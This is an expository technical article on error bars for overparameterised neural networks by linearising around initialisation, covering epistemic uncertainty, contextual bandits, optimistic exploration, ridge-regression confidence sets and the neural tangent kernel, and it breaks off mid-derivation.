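# Uncertainty Estimates for Overparameterised Neural Networks by Linearisation Around Initialisation

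## Uncertainty from limited data, and why exploration needs it

A neural network trained on limited data returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike its training examples, but no error bar. Linearisation around initialisation is one way to provide an error bar. It treats a very wide network as a linear model in its weights, near their random initial values, and then applies the confidence sets already developed for linear regression. Much of the work on the method concerns programs that must choose what to try next, where error bars help decide which options are worth trying again.

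### Networks, weights and width

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron, the building block of a network, as a function $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the total. A feed-forward network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

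The theory of linearisation mostly uses a plain version without biases, in which $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, write it as

$$f(x;\theta)=\sqrt{m}\,W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x))\big).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the input, the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ hold the weights, and $\theta$ is a single list of all their entries. The depth $L$ is the number of matrices. The width $m$ is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between the input and the output.

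Width makes these networks large, because every matrix between two hidden layers has $m^2$ entries. With $d=20$, $L=3$ and $m=1000$, for example, the three matrices have 20,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000 entries, for a total of 1,021,000 weights. If there are 10,000 training examples, the network has about a hundred weights per example. A network with more weights than training examples is called overparameterised.

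Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$. For examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with outcomes $r_1,\dots,r_n$, Zhou and colleagues minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-r_i\big)^2+\frac{m\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

The sum measures how badly the network fits the examples. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises moving away from the starting weights, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Gradient descent computes the slope of this total with respect to every weight, moves all the weights a small step downhill, and repeats.

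### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a news site has shown article A to 10,000 readers, of whom 500 clicked, and article B to 20 readers, of whom one clicked. The estimated click rate is 5% for both. Even if that estimate were exactly right, nobody could predict whether the next reader will click, and more data would not help. This noise in the outcomes is called aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the click rate itself is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is much larger for B. The usual standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for A and 4.9 for B, and B could easily have a true rate of 15%. Showing B to more readers would reduce this uncertainty.

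For a model with weights $\theta$, Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, writes the split as a sum of variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(f(x;\theta)\big).$$

On the right, $\theta$ ranges over the weight settings that remain plausible given the data $\mathcal D$. The first term is the average noise. The second measures how much the prediction at $x$ varies across these settings, and linearisation is meant to estimate it.

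The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. If the site started recording the hour of each visit, and readers clicked on B mostly in the evening, some of the apparent noise would become predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, has to specify that the data come from the relevant inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the unqualified definition, with inputs from two regions. In region 0 every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region 1 every outcome equals one hidden bit, fixed in advance, which has no influence on region 0. A learner that sees only region 0 can collect a million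 examples and still have exactly one bit of uncertainty about region 1, whereas a single example from region 1 would remove all of it. In a noisier variant, where a small share $\eta$ of the examples falls in region 1, the number of examples needed grows like $1/\eta$. For the news site, 10,000 more readers of article A would do little to improve the estimate for B, unless A and B share features that let a model generalise from one to the other.

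### More weights than data

The textbook error bar for a fitted model fails for overparameterised networks, and a small linear model fails in the same way. If the model has two weights and one training example, with input $(1,1)$ and outcome 2, then the weight settings $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ all fit perfectly. At the new input $(1,0)$ they predict 2, 1 and 0. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression inverts a matrix whose rank is at most the number of examples, so the inverse does not exist when weights outnumber examples. The standard noise estimate also fails, because it divides the leftover error by the number of examples minus the number of weights, and here the leftover error is zero and the divisor is negative.

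In classical theory, the plausible weights close in on a single point as examples accumulate. Rügamer points out that this requires a non-singular Fisher information matrix (roughly, every direction in weight space must affect the fit), a condition that overparameterised networks violate. Swapping two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, and so does splitting one neuron's contribution between two copies. The weights can therefore stay uncertain however much data there is, even when the function is fully determined. This uncertainty is harmless for prediction, unlike that in the two-weight example, where settings that agree on the data disagree elsewhere. A useful error bar has to distinguish between the two kinds.

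Bounds that treat all the functions a network can represent alike are no help. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) builds its discussion on a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks predicted well when trained on the real labels. If a class of functions can fit any labels, its worst-case gap between training error and error on new inputs is large, so a guarantee for the whole class is vacuous.

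Part of the explanation is that training favours some perfect fits over others. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from $(0,0)$ arrives at $(1,1)$, the perfect fit closest to the start. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this preference for small weights with good prediction in general; whether it helps depends on the problem. Error bars also require an assumption about the true function, because without one the data cannot exclude any prediction at a new input. Zhou and colleagues assume a limit on how far the weights must move from $\theta_0$ to reproduce the true function, and their algorithm must be given that limit.

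### Choosing while learning

Suppose the news site now chooses which of $K$ articles to show each reader. A feature vector $x_{t,a}$ encodes the device and past reading of reader $t$ and the subject and length of article $a$. The site shows article $a_t$ and records whether the reader clicks, but it has no data on what the reader would have done with the other articles. This is a contextual bandit. Zhou and colleagues model the reward as $h(x_{t,a_t})$ plus noise, where $h$ is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1.

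Regret measures how well the site does over $T$ rounds:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[h(x_{t,a_t^*})-h(x_{t,a_t})\big],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected reward for reader $t$. If a sports fan would click on the football story with probability 0.10 and on the budget story with probability 0.05, showing the budget story costs 0.05 of regret. Making that mistake with 10,000 such readers costs 500 clicks. A site that never learns has regret proportional to $T$. The aim is regret that grows more slowly, like $\sqrt T$, so that the average loss per reader goes to zero.

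Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, report that these methods have been deployed in news recommendation and mobile health. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a neural-network version to the reinforcement learning of language models, in experiments with three Qwen3 models and 21,723 mathematical problems.

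A greedy learner fits a model to all the clicks so far and shows the article with the best prediction. Foster and Rakhlin give a two-option example where this fails. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 3/4. The learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, option 2 returns 0, so the learner estimates its value as 0, below the 1/2 for option 1. It then picks option 1 forever and never gets the data to correct its estimate for option 2. In this case it loses an average of 1/4 per round, and since the case has probability 1/4, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least roughly $T/16$.

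Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study when a greedy learner gets trapped on an inferior option. They define a decoy as an alternative reward function whose best option is actually inferior, but which correctly predicts that option's reward. A learner that settles on this option sees exactly the rewards it expects, so it has no reason to try another. For finite sets of candidate reward functions, they prove that the greedy learner avoids linear regret from every possible starting dataset only if no decoy exists. The probability of getting trapped may be tiny, though, and greedy choice succeeds in linear contextual bandits when the contexts are diverse enough, because the variety leads the learner to try different options. When the only assumption is that similar inputs have similar rewards, greedy choice fails on almost every problem. Overparameterised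 networks are so flexible that they are presumably closer to this last case.

### Optimism

A crude remedy is to choose at random every so often. This works, but it keeps wasting rounds on options that are plainly bad. With 10 options and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Foster and Rakhlin's regret bounds are about 21,500 for occasional random choice and about 3,200 for a method called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

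Optimism means choosing by prediction plus uncertainty. The learner keeps an interval $[\ell(a),u(a)]$ for the expected reward $h(a)$ of each option and picks the option with the highest upper end. The distance from the prediction up to $u(a)$ is the exploration bonus. Suppose every interval contains the truth, and let $a^*$ be the best option and $a_t$ the chosen one. Then $h(a^*)\le u(a^*)\le u(a_t)$, and $h(a_t)\ge \ell(a_t)$, so

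$$h(a^*)-h(a_t)\le u(a_t)-\ell(a_t).$$

The regret in any round is at most the width of the chosen option's interval. A choice can therefore be far from the best only when its interval is wide, and in that case the trial helps to narrow it.

In the two-option trap, Foster and Rakhlin's formula with 1,000 rounds and 95% confidence gives a bonus of about $6/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. One unlucky zero cannot eliminate option 2, because the upper end of its confidence interval is still near 6, while the maximum reward is 1. Such guarantees are cautious, since the bonus takes 37 trials to drop below 1.

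Optimism can also fail when the candidate functions are too flexible for experience in one context to inform predictions in another. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with $N$ contexts in which a safe option always gives reward 1/2 and a bad one always gives 0. For each context, the candidate functions include one in which the bad option gives reward 1 only in that context. An optimistic learner tries the bad option in every new context, because its past observations don't rule out a reward of 1 there, and its regret reaches $N/2$. Optimism over all networks that fit the data could fail in the same way.

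Linear models avoid this problem. With $d$ features there are only $d$ independent directions to learn about, and Foster and Rakhlin's regret bound for the optimistic linear method is $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 features and 10,000 rounds that is 2,000, against a worst possible regret of 10,000. If each of a network's 1,021,000 weights counts as a feature, the bound becomes about 100 million. Even a bound that grows with the square root of the number of weights would be about 100,000, ten times the worst possible regret. Zhou and colleagues call such bounds vacuous.

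### Four claims

The case for error bars from a linearised network rests on four claims, each of which can fail separately.

1. A wide network is nearly linear in its weights near $\theta_0$. That is, $f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) is an early statement of the idea.
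2. Ridge regression (least squares with the penalty $\lambda$) on the gradients $g(x)$ gives a valid confidence set, one that contains weights reproducing the true reward function with the stated probability.
3. The confidence set is small enough to be useful, in spite of the million or more weights. The hope is that the gradients of real inputs occupy few directions, a number known as the effective dimension. Current work still leans on this: the regret bound in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) depends on how much information the gradient features can yield and only indirectly on the number of weights.
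4. Training stays close enough to $\theta_0$ for the linear approximation to hold. The formula returns a bonus in any case, so the output alone would not reveal that the weights had moved too far.

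## Confidence sets and exploration bonuses in ridge regression

When the reward is exactly linear in features that never change, the validity of the ridge-regression confidence set is a theorem. Let $g(x)$ be a list of $p$ numbers computed from the option $x$. In round $s$ the learner picks an option with features $g_s$ and sees the reward

$$r_s=g_s^\top\theta^*+\xi_s,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown weight vector and $\xi_s$ is noise. In the neural method, $g(x)$ will be the gradient at $\theta_0$, and $\theta^*$ will be the displacement from $\theta_0$ that reproduces the reward function. For now the features can be anything, as long as they stay fixed.

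### The ridge estimate and its two errors

After $t$ rounds, the ridge estimate $\hat\theta_t$ minimises $\sum_s(g_s^\top\theta-r_s)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_t=Z_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_sr_s,\qquad Z_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_sg_s^\top .$$

The design matrix $Z_t$ records which feature directions the learner has tried and how often. The penalty $\lambda$ makes $Z_t$ invertible even when features outnumber examples. With the single training input $(1,1)$ and outcome 2, $\lambda=1$ gives the estimate $(2/3,2/3)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to 0, the estimate approaches $(1,1)$, the perfect fit closest to the origin.

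Substituting the reward model into the estimate splits the error in two:

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta^*=Z_t^{-1}w_t-\lambda Z_t^{-1}\theta^*,\qquad w_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\xi_sg_s .$$

The first part comes from noise, and the second from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. It is natural to measure both in the norm $\|v\|_Z=\sqrt{v^\top Zv}$, which gives more weight to errors in directions with more data. In this norm the penalty's part is at most $\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta^*\|$, because every eigenvalue of $Z_t$ is at least $\lambda$.

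### A bound that survives adaptive choice

The noise part is harder because the learner's choice of $g_s$ depends on earlier noise. In the two-option trap, an unlucky zero made the learner abandon option 2, so no later results could offset it. After a lucky draw, the learner would have kept trying the option, and later results would have brought the average back towards the option's true mean. Averages from such data therefore tend to be too low, and the textbook formulas don't apply because they assume the inputs were fixed in advance. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári pointed out that several earlier papers had wrongly relied on this assumption, and proved a bound that doesn't need it.

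Their theorem needs a known limit $S$ on the length of $\theta^*$, and it needs noise that is $\nu$-sub-Gaussian given everything up to and including the choice of $g_s$:

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{u\xi_s}\mid\text{past},g_s\big]\le e^{u^2\nu^2/2}\quad\text{for every number }u.$$

This forces the noise to have mean zero and variance at most $\nu^2$. Any mean-zero noise within an interval of length $2\nu$ qualifies, so clicks, which are 0 or 1, have $\nu=1/2$. The theorem puts no condition on how the learner picks its options, except that it cannot see $\xi_s$ first. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

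$$\mathcal C_t=\{\theta:\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{Z_t}\le\gamma_t\},\qquad
\gamma_t=\nu\sqrt{\log\frac{\det Z_t}{\det\lambda I}+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S$$

in all rounds $t$ at once. The log-determinant grows with the variety of the data. The term in $\delta$ is the cost of extra confidence, and the last term covers the pull of the penalty.

The proof is short. Take $\nu=1$, fix a vector $u$, and define

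$$M_t(u)=\exp\Big(u^\top w_t-\tfrac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}(u^\top g_s)^2\Big).$$

Round $s$ multiplies this quantity by $\exp\big(\xi_s\,u^\top g_s-\tfrac12(u^\top g_s)^2\big)$. The learner fixes $g_s$ before the noise $\xi_s$ arrives, so we can treat $u^\top g_s$ as a constant, and the sub-Gaussian condition makes the expected factor at most 1. So $M_t(u)$ is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given the past, is never more than its current value, however the learner's choices depend on the past. The probability that such a process ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

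A large $M_t(u)$ reveals a large noise sum in the direction $u$, but nobody knows in advance which direction to watch. The proof therefore averages over all of them, with $u$ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance $I/\lambda$, as if the gambler split the initial stake among all directions. The average fortune still starts at 1 and still has no favourable odds, and the integral has a closed form:

$$\bar M_t=\Big(\frac{\det\lambda I}{\det Z_t}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\,w_t^\top Z_t^{-1}w_t\Big).$$

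If $\bar M_t$ stays below $1/\delta$, taking logarithms gives $w_t^\top Z_t^{-1}w_t<2\log(1/\delta)+\log(\det Z_t/\det\lambda I)$. Restoring $\nu$ and adding the term from the penalty gives $\gamma_t$. The bound is called self-normalised because the matrix that normalises the noise sum is built from the same data as the sum.

If no feature vector is longer than $B$, the log-determinant is at most $p\log\big(1+tB^2/(p\lambda)\big)$, so the radius grows at worst like $\nu\sqrt{p\log t}$. If the inputs were fixed in advance, a radius of order $\nu\sqrt p$ would be enough, so the extra factor $\sqrt{\log t}$ comes from choosing them adaptively. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), a preprint of the same work, notes that this factor cannot be removed in general.

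### From the ellipsoid to the bonus

For an option with features $g$, optimism asks for the largest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid predict. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta_t)=\big(Z_t^{-1/2}g\big)^\top\big(Z_t^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta_t)\big)\le\sqrt{g^\top Z_t^{-1}g}\;\gamma_t ,$$

and the weights $\hat\theta_t+\gamma_tZ_t^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^\top Z_t^{-1}g}$ lie on the edge of the ellipsoid and attain equality. The exploration bonus is therefore exactly

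$$\gamma_t\sqrt{g^\top Z_t^{-1}g},$$

and the learner picks the option with the highest $g^\top\hat\theta_t$ plus bonus. One ellipsoid covers every possible $g$, so the formula needs no correction for the number of options.

Take $\lambda=1$ and suppose the learner has seen the feature $(1,0)$ nine times and nothing else. Then $Z=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, and the square root in the bonus is

- $\sqrt{1/10}\approx0.32$ for $(1,0)$,
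- $1$ for $(0,1)$, which the data have not touched,
- $\sqrt{0.36/10+0.64}\approx0.82$ for $(0.6,0.8)$, which lies mostly in the untried direction.

A tenth observation of $(1,0)$ would lower its own value to 0.30 and leave that of $(0,1)$ at 1. A single observation of $(0.6,0.8)$ would lower its own value to 0.64 and that of $(0,1)$ to 0.79, so the learner would learn about an option it has never tried. In this way, linear features avoid the problem with $N$ unrelated contexts, where optimism failed.

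The size of a bonus depends as much on the multiplier as on the square root. With clicks as rewards ($\nu=1/2$), $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius after the nine rounds is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\log10+2\log20}+1\approx2.44$. The three bonuses are then 0.77, 2.44 and 2.01, although rewards never exceed 1. Raising the confidence level to 99% ($\delta=0.01$) increases the radius only to 2.70.

The bonus does not depend on the observed rewards. Nine identical rewards give the same bonus as nine widely scattered ones, so the user has to supply $\nu$ and $S$. The bonus also does not widen when the true reward is not linear in the features.

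### From bonuses to regret

Let $b_t=\sqrt{g_t^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}g_t}$ be the unscaled bonus of the option chosen in round $t$. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the regret of that round is at most the width of the chosen option's interval, $2\gamma_{t-1}b_t$. It is also at most 1 when expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total regret therefore stays small if the chosen bonuses can be large in only a few rounds.

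The determinant supplies the limit. Adding $g_tg_t^\top$ to the design matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1+b_t^2$, so

$$\log\frac{\det Z_T}{\det\lambda I}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1+b_t^2).$$

Each surprising choice uses up part of a budget. Call the left side $D_T$. Since $\min(1,b^2)\le2\log(1+b^2)$, the squared bonuses, capped at 1, add up to at most $2D_T$. In the example, the nine looks at $(1,0)$ had bonuses $1,\,1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt3$ and so on. Their squares add up to 2.83, against a limit of $2\log10\approx4.61$. One more application of Cauchy–Schwarz turns the sum of squares into a sum, and for $\gamma_T\ge1/2$

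$$R_T\le2\gamma_T\sqrt{2T\,D_T}.$$

With $D_T$ at most about $p\log T$, this is the $p\sqrt T$ rate up to logarithms.

The earlier figure of 2,000 left out the constants and logarithms. With them included, the regret bound for 20-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 over 10,000 rounds, with the same $\lambda$, $\nu$, $S$ and $\delta=0.05$ as before, is about 21,000, twice the worst possible regret. Over a million rounds the bound is about 352,000, or 0.35 per round, which is below the worst possible regret of 1 per round.

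In practice the method does much better than its guarantee. In a two-dimensional test over 10,000 rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude improvement over an earlier algorithm that used looser ellipsoids. They also showed that the learner can wait to recompute its optimistic weights until the determinant has grown by a constant factor, which happens only about $\log T$ times. In their test, this gave similar regret with about 350 times less computation.

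### Inner products only

A network with 1,021,000 weights would have a design matrix with about $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Valko, Korda and colleagues (2013), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits*, showed how to avoid ever writing it down. Let $G$ be the matrix with rows $g_1^\top,\dots,g_t^\top$, let $k(x,x')=g(x)^\top g(x')$ be the kernel, let $K=GG^\top$ hold the kernel values between past inputs, and let $k_x=Gg(x)$ hold those between the new input and the past ones. Multiplying out shows that $(G^\top G+\lambda I)G^\top=G^\top(K+\lambda I)$. Hence

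$$g(x)=G^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x+\lambda Z^{-1}g(x),$$

and taking the inner product with $g(x)$ gives

$$g(x)^\top Z^{-1}g(x)=\frac1\lambda\Big(k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x\Big).$$

The prediction becomes $k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}r$, where $r$ is the vector of past rewards, and the determinant ratio in the radius becomes $\det(I+K/\lambda)$. In the example, $K$ is a nine-by-nine matrix of ones. For $(0.6,0.8)$ the bracketed term is $1-0.36\times9/10=0.676$, and its square root is again 0.82.

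With 10,000 examples, $K$ has $10^8$ entries however many weights the network has. The number of features no longer appears in any formula, including the radius, whose log-determinant is a sum over at most $t$ eigenvalues of $K$. The sum is small enough to be useful only if the eigenvalues fall fast enough, which the effective dimension measures.

Valko and colleagues handled adaptivity differently. They proved their regret bound for a modified algorithm that sorts past rounds into subsets so that the rewards within each subset are independent given the features. Classical inequalities then apply to each subset, and for a finite number of options the regret grows like $\sqrt{pT}$ instead of $p\sqrt T$. The proof does not cover the plain algorithm, which uses all the data at once and is simpler to run.

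### The Gaussian-process reading

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. If the unknown function $f$ is drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel $k$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\lambda$, then the bracket in the kernel formula is the posterior variance of $f(x)$ given the data. The unscaled bonus is then the posterior standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, and the posterior mean is the ridge prediction.

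The bonus therefore has the same form as a Bayesian error bar, but with a larger multiplier. If the noise has standard deviation $\nu$ and each weight has prior standard deviation $\nu/\sqrt\lambda$, the posterior standard deviation is $\nu\sqrt{g^\top Z^{-1}g}$. The radius of 2.44 then corresponds to 4.9 posterior standard deviations, whereas a one-sided 95% Bayesian limit at a single input would use 1.6. The multiplier is larger because the ellipsoid has to hold for every $\theta^*$ of length at most $S$, at every input and in every round, while the Bayesian limit only has to be right on average over functions drawn from the prior.

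The two readings also imply different sets of plausible functions. With a prior standard deviation of 1/2 per weight, a draw of 1,021,000 weights has length about 505, so taking the prior literally would mean setting $S$ near 505 instead of 1. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting case of an infinite-dimensional feature space, where a draw from the process has infinite norm with probability one, so no finite $S$ covers it.

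They also give the posterior standard deviation a non-probabilistic meaning. With noise-free data, it is the largest error the fit can make at $x$ when the true weights have length 1. In the example, noise-free observations at $(1,0)$ would determine the first weight exactly but give no information about the second, so the error at $(0.6,0.8)$ could still be as large as 0.8. With noise, the posterior variance plus the noise variance has a similar worst-case meaning, over a larger class of functions that can also fit the noise.

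Valko and colleagues motivate the bonus differently, as the exact variance of the prediction under standard normal noise. This is true only without the penalty. In the example, the ridge prediction for $(0,1)$ is always 0, so its variance is 0, while the unscaled bonus is 1. The bonus has to cover the bias from the penalty as well as the error from the noise.

### Does the confidence set have to be valid?

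The theory prescribes $\gamma_t$, but practitioners often replace it with a tuned constant. LinUCB, the linear method that Li and colleagues introduced for news recommendation in 2010, did this, and experiments with neural networks do the same. The tuned ellipsoid may well exclude $\theta^*$, and then the argument from optimism fails. But Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* that LinUCB can still succeed.

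They replace the valid radius $\gamma$ by any fixed $\alpha>0$ and assume that the available options fill a convex region whose boundary curves everywhere, such as a ball or an ellipsoid. With high probability, and up to very slowly growing factors, the regret is then at most of order

$$\kappa\,\frac{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{pT},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the boundary curves and equals 1 for a ball. The valid radius appears only in the analysis, and the algorithm never uses it. The bound blows up as $\alpha$ goes to zero and the learner turns greedy.

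The curvature replaces optimism as the source of exploration. When the options form a ball, the best option for weights $\theta$ points in the direction of $\theta$, so any change in the direction of the optimistic weights changes the choice. The ellipsoid is longest in the direction with the least data, so even a tiny ellipsoid shifts choices slightly that way. These shifts add up, and after an initial phase the smallest eigenvalue of $Z_t$ grows at least in proportion to $\alpha\sqrt{t/p}$. The squared error of the estimated weights then falls like $1/\sqrt t$. On a curved boundary, a small error in direction reduces the reward only in proportion to the square of the error, so total regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

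The regret bound is smallest at $\alpha=\gamma$, where it improves on the classical bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. However, in simulations on a ten-dimensional ball, with 16,300 rounds and 48 runs per setting, $\alpha=\gamma/4$ gave the lowest regret, about 40% below that of the valid radius, although its bound is about twice as large. At that setting, the ellipsoid excluded the true weights in about three quarters of the rounds. Low regret is therefore poor evidence that the error bars are right, and someone who wants reliable intervals as well as good choices still needs the valid radius.

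Without the curvature condition, a small $\alpha$ can lead to linear regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a counterexample in which the options form a diamond with corners $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm\tfrac12)$ and the true weights are $(\tfrac14,1)$, so the best corner, $(0,\tfrac12)$, has expected reward $\tfrac12$ and $(1,0)$ has $\tfrac14$. With $\lambda=1$, noise of standard deviation 1/8, and any $\alpha$ up to 3/16, the learner starts with one of the long corners because their bonus is larger. If the early noise is not too unfavourable, the estimated reward of $(1,0)$ stays near 1/4, while the untried short corners have a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of at most about 0.09. In more than 49% of runs the learner never plays the best corner, so its regret is at least $T/4$. The valid radius for this problem is at least 1.34 at 95% confidence, which gives the short corners a bonus of at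 least 0.67, easily enough for the learner to try them.

A finite set of options also has corners, so the theorem does not cover the news site with its $K$ articles. The theorem also assumes the same options in every round, while the site's feature vectors change with each reader. This variation may help, since diverse contexts let greedy learners succeed, but the new analysis does not address it.

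## Linearising a network: gradient features and the neural tangent kernel

The ridge-regression confidence set needs features that stay fixed, and a neural network does not obviously have any, because training changes every hidden layer. The first-order Taylor expansion of the output around the starting weights $\theta_0$ supplies them:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

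The offset $f(x;\theta_0)$ is the output of the untrained network. The feature vector $g(x)$ has one entry per weight, the partial derivative of the output at $x$ with respect to that weight. Training changes only the parameter, the displacement $\theta-\theta_0$.

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but not in $x$, since $g(x)$ can be as nonlinear in $x$ as the network is. The approximation improves with width and worsens as the weights move away from $\theta_0$. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists lazy training, in which the weights barely move, among the assumptions behind the expansion.

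### Gradient features by hand

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, start from a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_ix).$$

They train only the hidden weights $w_i$. If the output weights $v_i$ train too, $\theta$ has $2m$ entries and the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\frac1{\sqrt m}\,v_i\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}=\frac1{\sqrt m}\,\sigma(w_ix).$$

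For $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$, the slope $\sigma'$ is 1 when the neuron is active (its input is positive) and 0 otherwise. The entry for $w_i$ is therefore zero for an inactive neuron, and for an active one it is the input times the neuron's output weight. The entry for $v_i$ is the neuron's current activation. Take four neurons with $w=(1,-1,2,-2)$ and $v=(1,-1,-1,1)$:

| $x$ | $f(x;\theta_0)$ | Entries for $w_1,\dots,w_4$ | Entries for $v_1,\dots,v_4$ |
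|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1 |

Under the first-order expansion, raising both $w_1$ and $v_1$ by 0.1 moves the output at $x=1$ from −0.5 to −0.4. The exact new output is −0.395. The difference of 0.005 comes from the product of the two changes, which the expansion drops.

### The neural tangent kernel

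The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two gradient vectors, $k(x,x')=g(x)^\top g(x')$. It measures how much training on one input changes the prediction at another. A small gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the squared error for an example $(x',r)$ changes the output at $x$ by about $\eta\,k(x,x')\,(r-f(x'))$. In the four-neuron network, $k(1,1)=1.75$, $k(1,2)=3.5$ and $k(1,-1)=0$. If the reward at $x'=1$ is 1, the error there is 1.5, and a step of 0.1 raises the output at 1 by about 0.26 and at 2 by about 0.53. The output at −1 does not change, because no neuron is active at both 1 and −1.

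A kernel computed from an actual network is an empirical NTK, and it depends on the random draw of the weights. For the one-hidden-layer network it is a sum of two averages over neurons:

$$k(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma(w_ix)\sigma(w_ix')+\frac{xx'}m\sum_{i=1}^m v_i^2\,\sigma'(w_ix)\sigma'(w_ix').$$

As $m$ grows, the averages converge to their expected values, which give the infinite-width NTK, $k_\infty$. With standard normal $w_i$ and $v_i=\pm1$, $k_\infty(1,1)=1$. The empirical value has standard deviation $\sqrt{2/m}$, about 0.71 for four neurons and 0.045 for a thousand, so the small network's value of 1.75 is within ordinary random variation.

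Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that the same thing happens at any depth. Leaving out biases and constants, the limit follows a recursion over layers:

$$k_\infty^{(l+1)}=k_\infty^{(l)}\cdot\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(u')]+\mathbb E[\sigma(u)\sigma(u')],\qquad k_\infty^{(1)}(x,x')=x^\top x'.$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are the jointly Gaussian inputs that a neuron in layer $l$ receives for $x$ and $x'$. The second term comes from the weights of the newest layer, and the first from all the layers below it. The formula depends only on $\sigma$, the depth and the variance of the initialisation, not on the particular random weights.

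### What the kernel says about training

Suppose gradient descent minimises half the sum of squared errors in very small steps. By the chain rule, a network of any width obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta_t)=\sum_i k_t(x,x_i)\,\big(r_i-f(x_i;\theta_t)\big),$$

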